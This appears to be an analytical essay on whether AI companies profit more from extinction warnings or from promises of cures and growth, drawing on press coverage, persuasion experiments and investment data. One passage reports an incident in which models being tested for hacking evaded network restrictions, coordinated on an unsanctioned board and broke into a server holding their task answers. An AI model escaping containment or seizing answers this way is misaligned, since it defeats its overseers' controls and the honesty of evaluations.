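# Do AI Companies Gain More from Promising Great Benefits or from Warning of Extinction?

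## The two messages and the dispute over motives

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the chief executives of all three have signed a public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. Their industry also promises cures for disease and great wealth. Companies ordinarily promise benefits from what they sell, so the warning is much harder to explain than the promises.

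Other industries have instead played down the dangers of their products. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, AlgorithmWatch describes a December 1953 meeting of American cigarette executives, held after scientific findings made government curbs on smoking a possibility. The executives decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly. Experts for Meta and YouTube also called for more research in 2026 litigation over addictive design. A reader commenting on Newport's *Dear AI Companies*, an attack on what Newport calls the labs' "doom trolling", wrote that fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their business carried grave risks and worked hard to hide this.

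Critics of the AI companies say the companies warn of extinction to advertise their products. To others this sounds absurd. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) imagines sending away a door-to-door salesman and calling the FBI after hearing a pitch for a "Cursed Microwave" that cooks perfectly but paralyzes its owners and has a 2 to 25 percent chance of destroying the human race.

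A *danger warning* is any public statement by an AI company or its staff that its technology could do grave harm. A *benefit promise* is a public claim that AI will bring very large medical gains (cures, longer lives) or economic ones (growth, abundance). The *marketing hypothesis* is the claim that companies issue danger warnings because doing so serves their commercial or political interests. Its supporters disagree about which interests. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), points to investment. Critics cited in Axios's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also point to regulation that would favor the dominant firms. Critics in the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* think that talk of apocalypse distracts people from harm that AI is already doing.

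### An example of each message

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. Leaders from Meta, another large AI developer, had not signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

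The sentence contains no proposal, so a chief executive could sign it without promising to do anything differently. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message", and that the aim was to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies. Two months earlier, few people at the leading labs had signed another open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. Hendrycks described the May statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then voiced their worries only in private.

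The statement drew suspicion within hours. The Los Angeles Times, in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz had called the Center's funding opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected to AI executives' calls for regulation. The newspaper also quoted its columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March, before the statement, that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served Altman's marketing strategy. A day later Griffin (2023), in *The real reason companies are warning*, likened the statement to "a reverse marketing campaign" but called the danger "very real indeed".

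The obvious example of a benefit promise is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay Amodei published in October 2024 about how the world might look "if everything goes right", with great advances in health, prosperity and peace. In it, he writes that he thinks most people underestimate both how good and how bad AI could be, and that he expects Anthropic to keep talking mostly about the risks. In January 2026 he published a warning, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he doubts whether human institutions are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), described it as a sequel to the earlier essay.

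One man signed the extinction statement, wrote the best-known account of the benefits, and returned to the dangers fifteen months later, so the comparison is not simply between two kinds of company. A company can send both messages and choose how much of each to send, when, and to whom. It can even put the danger in an advertisement. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a commercial about asking "hard questions" that hints at a lethal outcome.

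### Four questions that people run together

The Spanish science information service SMC Spain held a briefing in September 2026. *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026) lists the questions it advertised: whether AI could kill us all, what evidence supports the warnings, whether it is all a marketing campaign, and whether financial interests lie behind calls to slow down. Much of the public argument treats an answer to one such question as if it settled the others. It is better to consider four such questions separately.

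- Do warnings pay? The comparison here is with silence. A warning pays if the company ends up with more revenue, capital or talent, or with friendlier laws, than it would have had by saying nothing about danger.
- Do warnings pay better than benefit promises? A warning might beat silence and still earn less than a promise of cures would have earned. Since companies can send both messages, there is also a practical version of this question: what does a warning add to, or subtract from, the promises a company is making anyway?
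- Are the speakers sincere? This concerns what executives and researchers believe, and people can profit from saying what they believe.
- Is the danger real? This concerns the behavior of machines and of the people who use them. The speaker's bank balance has no effect on it.

Writers differ on whether the warnings are sincere and whether they help sell AI, and they combine the answers in nearly every way. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, discusses Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September with a warning that he said was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that the risks can be real while the warning also sells, "intentional or not", so the marketing works without anybody lying. Smith thinks the fears are sincere but make a terrible pitch. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, also believes the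 executives, and argues that such warnings would be an "incredibly dumb" corporate plot. Seymour treats the warnings as a pitch and extinction as a fantasy.

The plainest defense of separating motive from danger comes from a set of answers to readers of a book that argues for halting the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* argues that the danger is equally real whether or not talking about it is profitable. It does allow that the profit motive "can tell us a little" about how far to trust the executives, which matters because most outsiders cannot inspect the technology and have to rely partly on testimony.

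AI companies did not invent the fear of AI. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, the researcher Katja Grace recalls staying in 2009 with a circle of about twenty people in the San Francisco Bay Area who already worried about AI. DeepMind dates from 2010, OpenAI from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021. A reader of Grace's post accepted this but asked whether the companies were using the fear for publicity, which the reader could not rule out. The marketing hypothesis is worth testing only as a claim about how companies use the fear. A company can use an old idea because it is good for business, even if its founders held that idea long before they had anything to sell.

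### Which danger, and who is speaking

An *extinction warning* is a danger warning that names human extinction, or permanent loss of human control, as a possible result. Many danger warnings are narrower. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, distinguishes the fear that people will use AI to design biological weapons, launch cyberattacks or cripple infrastructure from the fear that an AI system will deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. Other warnings are about jobs. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, notes that Altman spoke of "existential risk" in 2023 but that he and his peers have lately preferred to talk about AI as a job killer.

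These warnings differ considerably as things to say about a product. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make a model called Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing its "large increase in capabilities," as quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. That warning concerns what one product can already do, so a listener can take it seriously without holding any view about extinction. A forecast that office jobs will vanish is an even stranger thing to say about a product, because employees hear a threat in it, while employers may hear a promise of lower costs. Smith considers the talk of jobs the companies' worst mistake, worse than the talk of extinction, and thinks they should emphasize terrorism instead because ordinary people have seen terrorism and do not believe in killer machines.

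Much of the available evidence about what AI companies gain or lose from warnings concerns narrower warnings about specific capabilities. If a bank buys a system after hearing that it is dangerously good at finding flaws in software, the sale shows the value of a claim about software. It does not show whether the AI company would have gained anything by adding that the system's successors might kill everyone.

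Some statements do not clearly warn of extinction. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Smith counts this among the forecasts of doom, and it may well be one, but the phrase does not name extinction. Altman has warned both of extinction and of other harms. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering* points out that in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but that before Congress in 2023 he instead listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects. Two weeks after that Senate hearing, held on May 16, he signed the extinction statement.

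It also matters who is speaking. A company chooses what to say in an official announcement, such as the one about Mythos, so announcements are the best evidence of what it thinks is useful to say. A chief executive's essay or signature is nearly as good. A post by an employee is weaker evidence of company strategy, because the employee may be speaking without approval or against the company's wishes. When Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon in September 2026, Axios found that people saw the post as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. The post alone does not show which reading is right. Only the second fits the marketing hypothesis, and establishing it would require some sign that the company arranged the post or at least welcomed it.

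A departing employee has less reason to promote the firm, though he may still own shares in it. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects Coxon's forecast but values his account of how people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, since Coxon had worked at the two companies for about three years in total. Such testimony helps show whether people at these companies are sincere, but it is much weaker evidence about when humanity might end.

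### The audiences

A message's value to an AI company depends on how six audiences respond to it. Customers pay for the product. Investors supply capital, and there may soon be many more, since Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were heading for stock market listings. Recruits choose where to work. The public can accept the technology or turn against it, lawmakers can restrict the companies or protect them, and courts can hold them liable for harm.

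These audiences want different things, so a message can succeed with one and fail with another. An investor who hears that AI could overpower humanity may conclude that the market for it is enormous. A voter who hears the same thing bears the risk but owns no shares. A researcher who already fears AI may want to work for the company that admits the danger, or may decide that nobody should work there. A legislator can treat a warning as a reason to consult the company as an expert, or equally as a reason to stop it. A plaintiff's lawyer will see a dated record that the company knew of the danger. Promises of benefits also divide listeners. A hospital may want a promised cure, while a court may one day ask whether the company had grounds for promising it.

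People inside and outside the labs understand even numerical risk estimates differently. Axios explains that inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders compare it with the risk they would accept from an aircraft or a drug, which is far below 10%. A company also cannot easily give each audience a different message, because voters can read an interview meant for investors. Axios concluded in its *Behind the Curtain* column of September 2026 that almost every version of the companies' pitch sounds suspicious to somebody. Americans who hear that today's AI will transform their lives see little in their own experience to justify the excitement. If they hear that future AI will be vastly more powerful, they ask why the companies are racing to build it.

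### The reply to the marketing hypothesis

The most common reply to the marketing hypothesis is that companies do want to look powerful but don't need to talk about extinction to do so. A machine that could cure cancer or double economic growth would have to be about as impressive as one that could wipe out humanity. Promising cures therefore advertises the same power without frightening customers, angering voters or giving legislators a reason to intervene. On this reasoning, a company that cared only about profit would talk about cures, so the companies that also talk about extinction must have a motive other than profit.

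The reply depends on two claims. The first is that listeners believe a promise of cures as readily as a warning. Amodei himself has denied this. In an August 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that saying AI will cure cancer has become a cliché and that most people think it deceptive. The second claim is that warning of extinction harms a company more than it helps, across all six audiences combined.

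## How a danger warning can help sell AI to customers, investors and recruits

People who accept the marketing hypothesis think that warning of extinction helps a company at least as much as it harms it. They think the warning helps sell AI, and they have described several ways it could. Some of these work only for a narrow warning about the danger of one product. Others would work equally well for a promise of cures, so they cannot explain why a company would choose to frighten people instead.

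### Danger as evidence of power

The simplest argument is that a technology able to end civilization must also be good at many other things. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," writes Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College. He makes the same argument about investors. AI is extremely expensive to build and its business model is still speculative, so the companies have to explain what all the capital is for. It is easier to justify such sums for a technology that might destroy the species than for a tool that drafts emails.

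The argument predates the current wave of warnings. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark in 2023 that "doomsaying is great marketing", although he thought most signers of that year's extinction statement were sincere. Brian Merchant had argued in the spring that a company selling fearsome power need not worry about scaring off customers. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who quoted Merchant in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (2023), added a comparison with Facebook. Critics had blamed the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which used Facebook data, for the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's victory in 2016. The journalist Joseph Bernstein pointed out that such alarm helps Facebook sell advertising, since advertisers would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. Weiss-Blatt thinks talk of superintelligence appeals to AI investors and future employees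 in the same way.

This pattern is called *criti-hype*, criticism of a technology that accepts its makers' claims about its power and so spreads them. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He applied it mostly to outsiders. He objected, for instance, that Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of social media, had offered no evidence that designers can make users think thoughts they did not intend. In 2024 he complained that scholars who deplore the harms of technology tend to study the latest hyped inventions instead of the things already hurting people, according to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*.

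Richard Seymour, in Jacobin, applies the word "criti-hype" to warnings from the companies' own staff. A critic who repeats a company's claims gives them independent support, and the company pays nothing for it. But employees aren't independent, so the company gets this benefit from their warnings only once outsiders pass them on.

Danger warnings often help sell AI. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) traces an unsettling story about OpenAI's GPT-4 to the "system card" that the company published with the model. A system card is a voluntary account of a model's training and failures. This one left out the testers' prompts and interventions, which made the model look more independent than it had been. The historian Yuval Noah Harari then repeated the story to a wide audience. The magazine suggests that such publicity is the best kind of advertising, and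 that money can't buy it.

Seymour also thinks the exaggeration in criti-hype depends on sliding from one meaning of "goal" to another. Researchers may say that a model has a goal when they mean only that its outputs follow a regular pattern, which such language helps them predict. But extinction scenarios require the goal to be a real cause that produces further goals, such as self-preservation and gathering resources.

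Seymour's example is a break-in of July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had relaxed their usual refusals. The models worked out that a server at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, held the solutions to their tasks. They got around the restrictions on their network access and hacked the server. *The extinction pitch* (Seymour, 2026), a second printing of the essay, describes this as models doing what OpenAI had instructed them to do, in a market where OpenAI competes with Anthropic. "Nothing went rogue," he writes. That is hard to reconcile with the findings of METR, an independent evaluation group, which reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI may still have liked some of the coverage, since the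 incident was a serious failure of control but also demonstrated skill at hacking, and a customer could notice either.

A danger warning helps sell a product only if buyers think the dangerous ability is the one they would be paying for. Some products are dangerous because they work badly, as a car with bad brakes is, and that kind of danger doesn't make them worth more. Hacking ability plausibly meets the condition, since a model that finds security holes for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner. Extinction risk meets it only partly. The scenario requires great ability, which customers want, but it also requires that the system stop obeying its owner, which is one of the worst defects a business product could have.

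A promise of cures advertises the same power, but a warning is in one respect easier to keep making. Patients can notice that a promised cure has not arrived, while humanity's survival so far does not refute a warning about more powerful future systems. An extinction warning could therefore help a company look powerful without showing results, provided people believe it. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, points to this lack of evidence when she describes the companies' alarms as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", in remarks to the BBC reported in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

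Merchant once considered the extinction warning good for OpenAI's sales. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (Merchant, 2026), he still denies that AI will exterminate humanity, but he now thinks the idea may also help fuel the movement against the large technology companies, including OpenAI.

### Admitting a fault in order to be believed

The most promising argument for the marketing hypothesis is that a warning may make a company's promises more believable. Advertising researchers distinguish a one-sided message, which makes only favorable claims, from a *two-sided message*, in which the seller also admits a fault in the product so that people will believe the praise. Listeners usually know that a seller might praise a product just to get their money, which makes them less sure that the product is good. A seller who volunteers a fault seems to be describing the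 product honestly, so listeners may believe the praise that comes with it. If, as Amodei complains, most people consider it deceptive to say that AI will cure cancer, then being frank about the danger might make that claim somewhat more believable.

Experiments support a modest version of this idea. In *When transparency pays off*, Hernandez, Costa Filho and Strano (2022) showed 140 business students in Brazil an advertisement for a cable television service. Half saw the line "We have the best price in the market", and the other half saw the same line preceded by an admission that the service did not have the most high-definition channels. The researchers also measured each student's general distrust of advertising on a scale from 1 to 7.

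The admission made the advertisement more credible only to students who scored above 4.57 for distrust, about 65 percent of the sample. It increased intention to buy only among those who scored above 5.34, or 39 percent. At that threshold, intention to buy rose by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Among less suspicious students, the admission changed neither credibility nor intention to buy. The result fits the idea that people who know how advertising works reward a seller for appearing honest.

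This is encouraging for the hypothesis, since many people distrust AI companies. But a more credible seller isn't necessarily more persuasive, because a customer may conclude both that the seller is honest and that the product is worse than he thought. Hernandez and colleagues explain that earlier research, including Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of two-sided advertising, consistently found gains in credibility, but the evidence on intention to buy was much less clear.

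Pooled results from persuasion research as a whole are less favorable to the hypothesis. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalyzed experiments on 30 message design choices, three of which bear on danger warnings. For each choice, they measured the difference in persuasiveness between two versions of a message as a correlation, *r*, where zero means that both persuade equally well. They also calculated a prediction interval, the range that should contain the true effect in 95 percent of similar future experiments.

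| Choice of message | Results pooled | Average difference (*r*) | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two-sided instead of one-sided | 107 | −0.002 | −0.277 to 0.273 |
| Strong threat instead of weak threat | 48 | 0.100 | −0.396 to 0.551 |
| Recommended action depicted as more effective | 24 | 0.198 | −0.148 to 0.501 |

The average advantage of a two-sided message is thus almost exactly zero, across more than 20,000 participants. That does not mean that admitting a fault never matters. The interval is wide and nearly symmetrical, so an admission may help noticeably in one case and do about as much harm in the next. (O'Keefe and Hoeken left out Eisend's meta-analysis because it counted several measurements from the same participants separately. Their figure covers persuasion in general, while his covered advertising.)

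Messages that raise an objection and leave it unanswered did slightly worse on average than messages that never raised it. AI companies do not have an answer to the extinction objection. When Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, he said that Anthropic was trying to prevent this and had not yet solved the problem. His statement was candid, but it is the less persuasive kind of two-sided message because it leaves the objection unanswered.

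The importance of the fault also matters. Hernandez and colleagues explain that admitting a very important fault may hurt the product more than the added credibility helps it, while admitting a trivial one may not increase credibility at all. They therefore chose faults of middling importance. The number of high-definition channels, for example, had ranked fifth of seven features in a preliminary test. In another experiment, they advertised a winter jacket as heavy but extremely warm, after telling participants that lightness was one of a jacket's less important qualities.

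Taken at face value, extinction cannot be a fault of middling importance, because no feature of a product could matter more than whether it kills the buyer and everyone else. A defender of the marketing hypothesis can reply that customers don't take the warning at face value, and they might have decent reasons not to. The warning usually concerns a future system, so it need not count against the one on sale. It also concerns AI in general, so a company that issues it concedes nothing to its rivals, whereas the cable company admitted that other services had more channels. And an individual buyer's decision makes almost no difference to the risk, since a law firm that refuses to buy a chatbot will be no safer if somebody else builds a machine that kills everyone.

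If customers do reason like this, however, the admission does much less to make the company credible. The cable company earned trust because its statement could have lost it a sale. A fault that belongs to future products, applies equally to every competitor and has no bearing on the purchase is unlikely to lose the seller many sales, and a suspicious customer can see that. So the less an extinction warning hurts sales, the less reason it gives anyone to believe the rest of the pitch. Suspicious customers have also had years to read that the warnings are marketing, and once they accept that explanation, they will discount the warnings as they discount praise.

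Narrower danger warnings fit the research much better. They resemble the jacket example, where weight and warmth plausibly go together, so a buyer can take the fault as evidence of the merit. The warning "This model is dangerously good at breaking into computers" likewise ties a fault to a merit. A security team has an obvious use for such a model and can take precautions against the danger.

### The company that looks safest

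A danger warning can also direct customers toward the company that issues it, because people who come to think AI is dangerous may prefer the supplier that seems most worried. Altman made this case for OpenAI in 2023, when he told ABC News that other developers would not adopt the safety limits that OpenAI did, and that people should be happy that his company was "a little bit scared". Seymour describes the more general form of the argument, in which the risk justifies building AI because, if conscientious people do not build it with proper constraints, somebody worse will build it without those constraints.

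Persuading the world that AI is powerful helps every AI company, including those that stay silent and let others frighten people, but a reputation for caution belongs to one company. The desire for that reputation therefore better explains why a particular firm would spread a warning itself. This explanation suits Anthropic especially, because its founders left OpenAI saying that they wanted to concentrate on safety.

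But the customer has to gain something from the supplier's caution. A hospital benefits directly if its supplier's model leaks fewer patient records or makes fewer damaging changes to its files. Choosing the more careful laboratory doesn't protect the hospital from extinction, because a catastrophe caused by a careless one would kill its staff and patients too. Customers should therefore favor safe suppliers mainly in response to warnings about leaks, errors and misuse. Warning of extinction might still help sales indirectly, if buyers assume that a company worried about extinction must also be careful with their data. That assumption is a guess about the company's character, and a reliable product or an independent security audit would be better evidence.

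### Fear of being left behind

Many buyers may worry less about AI threatening humanity than about competitors using it. Calo writes that AI may threaten humanity in the long term, but that the near-term fear for anyone who does not bring it into a business, government agency or classroom is of being left behind. The sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote a book on AI hype with Bender, told KQED that the pitch varies by audience: managers hear that competitors will overtake them, teachers that they are failing to prepare students for future jobs, and workers that colleagues using AI will get ahead of them.

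Selling through the fear of falling behind has firmer support than selling by admitting a fault. In the experiments that O'Keefe and Hoeken pooled, strong threats were on average slightly more persuasive than weak ones, and messages also did better when they depicted the recommended action as more effective. The company sells an effective remedy for the fear of falling behind, since a manager who worries that rivals are using AI can buy a subscription the same day.

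An extinction warning gives customers no way to protect themselves by buying the product, since the purchase does nothing to reduce the risk and might increase it by financing further development. The warning can help sales only indirectly, by persuading a manager that AI is powerful enough to benefit his competitors and that he should therefore buy it too. A forecast of rapid growth leads him to the same conclusion more directly, without raising the prospect of extinction.

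Governments are a partial exception, since a state may want a technology because it is dangerous, as states wanted nuclear weapons. Few private customers have that reason to buy. Calo expects American policymakers to respond to talk of existential risk by insisting that China must not develop the technology first.

### GPT-2, Mythos Preview and a television advertisement

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but declined to release the full version. It worried that people could use the model to write false news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. Extinction was not among its concerns. The company released a small version immediately, larger ones over the following months, and the complete model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

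OpenAI gained a great deal of press attention for what would otherwise have been a technical announcement, but it gained no customers for GPT-2 because it was not selling it. Its first commercial service opened in 2020 with a later model. The publicity may not explain Microsoft's $1 billion investment in the company in July 2019. OpenAI had set up a profit-seeking arm in March to raise such money, and Microsoft wanted a major customer for its cloud computing business. The text samples OpenAI published were also remarkable by the standards of 2019, and could have impressed journalists and investors even if the company had released everything on the first day.

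Withholding GPT-2 also gave skeptics a reason to doubt the next warning, because no disaster followed when the full model came out. OpenAI can fairly say that it was being careful under uncertainty, and that a precaution is not a mistake just because nothing went wrong. But outsiders can't easily tell a sensible precaution from an exaggerated one.

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 for a more specific reason, which was that the model was very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company gave access only to selected organizations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could look for flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. It called the program Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in free use of the model.

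The marketing hypothesis is most plausible here. Some of the world's most desirable corporate customers got to use the product early, while everyone else learned that they could not have it, and scarcity can make people want a thing more. The product was also dangerous for nearly the same reason it was valuable, which is when a warning should help sales most.

Most of that gain could have come from the model's abilities without any warning. A bank that wants to find holes in its software will want a model that finds them, whether the supplier calls it dangerous or excellent. Restricting access also meant giving up sales to other customers, at least for a while. That would be an odd choice for a company interested only in revenue, unless the model was too expensive to run for everybody or the company expected the excitement to bring in more money later. Security is a simpler explanation, because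 a tool for breaking into computers is dangerous in the wrong hands and letting defenders use it first is an obvious precaution.

Three months later Anthropic ran a commercial about the dangers of AI during the World Cup quarterfinal between Argentina and Switzerland. According to Landymore, it opens with a burning house and shows what appears to be surveillance footage of a crowd, with software scanning every face, while a voice asks whether AI can be trusted. Another voice asks who will "hit the brakes if we need to", and the picture cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The tagline is "There's hope in hard questions", and Anthropic said in its announcement that addressing such questions is its job.

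It follows the textbook design for a two-sided message almost exactly, except that the fault it admits is much larger. It raises the viewer's worst fear and then presents the company as the one taking that fear seriously. Landymore saw it as an attempt to persuade viewers that Anthropic's people are "the good guys". Many viewers online were not persuaded. One popular post mocked it for illustrating superintelligence with half a second of gravestones, and Altman wrote that he had thought the message was satire.

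The advertisement got attention, as most advertisements shown during a World Cup quarterfinal would, but it is unclear whether it sold anything. Online mockery is a poor measure of the television audience's reaction because viewers who approved had little reason to post about it, and a rival chief executive is not a neutral reviewer. Anthropic could have tested the advertisement by showing the full commercial in some regions and a version without the cemetery in others, then comparing new subscriptions. No such comparison seems to be public.

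The advertisement is also unusual. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials from recent years and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. People in such commercials use AI to organize book clubs, write children's fan letters and help with eulogies. This counts against the simplest version of the marketing hypothesis. Companies have the most control over their message, and the clearest commercial purpose, in paid television commercials, so if doom were the best way to sell AI to consumers, one would expect to see more of it there. The best defense of the hypothesis is that warnings reach the public free through the news, so companies can use paid commercials to make the product seem friendly. That could be true, but the warnings would then be at best a supplement to the promises.

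### What customers, investors and recruits have done

Evidence about business customers is suggestive but badly confounded. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in July 2025 that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in businesses' use of large language models, with a share of 32 percent to OpenAI's 25 percent. Anthropic is the company best known for worrying about safety, but Menlo attributed much of its success to its models' particular skill at programming. OpenAI's leaders had also signed the same extinction statement, so the figures do not compare a company that warns with one that stays silent.

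Researchers could ask purchasing managers to choose between imaginary suppliers that differ in price, performance, security record and public statements about extinction. This would be more informative than asking buyers whether they value safety, because hardly anyone would say no. It would also separate a preference for secure products from a preference for executives who warn of extinction, since people use the word "trust" for both.

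The usual evidence that warnings of danger attract investors is the AI companies' high valuations. Seymour remarks that apocalyptic claims have not hurt these valuations and cites internal reports that put Anthropic's at $965 billion. This shows that an AI company can talk about extinction for years and still raise money, but not that the talk helped. Anthropic might be worth as much or more if its executives had discussed only medicine. Investors also considered revenue and the quality of the models, and general enthusiasm for AI raised the value of many companies that never mentioned extinction.

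Economists have a standard way to separate the effect of an announcement from everything else that moves a share price. In an event study, a researcher first uses a period before the announcement to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. The *abnormal return* is whatever that relationship fails to explain on the day of the announcement:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

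Here α is the share's average return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share responds to the market. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market rises 1 percent and the share rises 3 percent on the day of an extinction warning, the expected return is 1.2 percent and the abnormal return is the remaining 1.8 percent.

One such day proves little, because a move of 1.8 percent is ordinary if the share's unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 2 percent. If the average move across 25 separate warnings were also 1.8 percent, the standard error would be 2 divided by the square root of 25, or 0.4 percent, and chance would be a poor explanation. The researcher would then calculate the average for benefit promises and compare the two to see whether warnings raise the share price more.

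The events have to isolate the effect of a warning, however, and the famous ones do not. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it told investors on the same day that the model was dangerous and that it was very capable, so if a share had risen, there would be no way to tell which news had moved it. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 is a better candidate because it came with no product, though investors who already knew the signers' opinions may have learned little from it.

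A more basic obstacle is that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when they issued these warnings. Both were still planning stock market listings in October 2026, according to Serazio. A private company's value becomes visible mainly when it raises money, and months of other news pass between rounds. Researchers could study listed companies that own part of a laboratory, but the effect would be small. If a stake makes up 5 percent of an investor's value, a warning that raised the laboratory's value by 10 percent would lift the investor's shares by only 0.5 percent. There appears to be no event study of extinction warnings, so confident claims that they raise or lower valuations rest on impressions.

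If an AI company listed its shares, daily prices would be available, but its warnings would be harder to interpret. American securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose important risks, so a prospectus may mention catastrophe because a lawyer insisted on it.

An extinction warning probably helps AI companies most in recruitment. It need not deceive anyone, since researchers who already fear AI may prefer a company that admits the danger. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports a complaint from some researchers concerned with present harms, who believe that the focus on existential risk helps recruit people for the companies causing those harms. The paper does not measure this effect, and it lists whether AI companies benefit from attention to existential risk as a point of disagreement.

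SignalFire, another venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. A reputation for taking the danger seriously could explain this, but engineers may also have liked Anthropic's models, wanted more independence or thought its shares would rise faster. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask people about their beliefs before they chose an employer, then check whether those most afraid of extinction accepted less money to work at the company that talked about it.

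Employees who join because of the danger may also leave because of it. Coxon said publicly when he resigned that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. A company that attracts people by telling them human survival is at stake should expect some of them to criticize it publicly when they think it isn't acting accordingly.

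## What promises of cures and growth earn, and where they fail

The most detailed promise of AI's benefits from the head of an AI company is still Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei writes that he had said so little about benefits before because he thought market forces would bring most of them anyway, whereas people could still do a great deal about the risks. He also feared that AI companies praising their own technology "can come off like propagandists".

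### What the companies promise

Amodei bases his predictions on what he calls "powerful AI", a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could work alone on a task for weeks, and would run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it might arrive as early as 2026, or much later. He expects biology and medicine to advance as much in the five to ten years after it arrives as human researchers would have managed in fifty to a hundred years without it.

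Amodei reasons that a handful of discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR and mRNA vaccines, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Scientists make about one a year, and a small number of people make most of them, often long after they first became possible. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that biology is short of talent, and that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. He doubts it could make them a hundred times as frequent, because cells take time to grow and some experiments need the results of earlier ones.

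The results he foresees include treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most mental illness, a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer cases and deaths, and a human lifespan of 150 years. He supports some of this by extending old trends. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so another century of progress might double it again, although he admits that the earlier gain came mostly from saving children, not from slowing old age. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that pace they would fall by 87 percent in a century, but a 95 percent fall would take almost 150 years.

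Amodei is less confident about growth, because economies depend heavily on what governments and other people do. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is growth of 20 percent a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where output per person is about $2,000 a year, to China's current level in five to ten years. China's is about $13,000. At 20 percent a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so even the dream scenario would take the full ten years, and longer if the population grows.

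The month before, Sam Altman of OpenAI had published a shorter and looser promise, *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024). He predicted that within a couple of decades people would do things that would have seemed like magic to their grandparents. Eventually they would repair the climate, found a colony in space and discover all of physics. He expected "massive prosperity" in a future "so bright that no one can do it justice". *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (Axios, 2024) contrasted those words with the industry's ongoing debate over whether AI could deliver what its makers had already promised. Altman conceded that AI would disrupt the labor market and that the story would not be entirely positive. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry, published a marked-up copy of the essay and called it a sales pitch.

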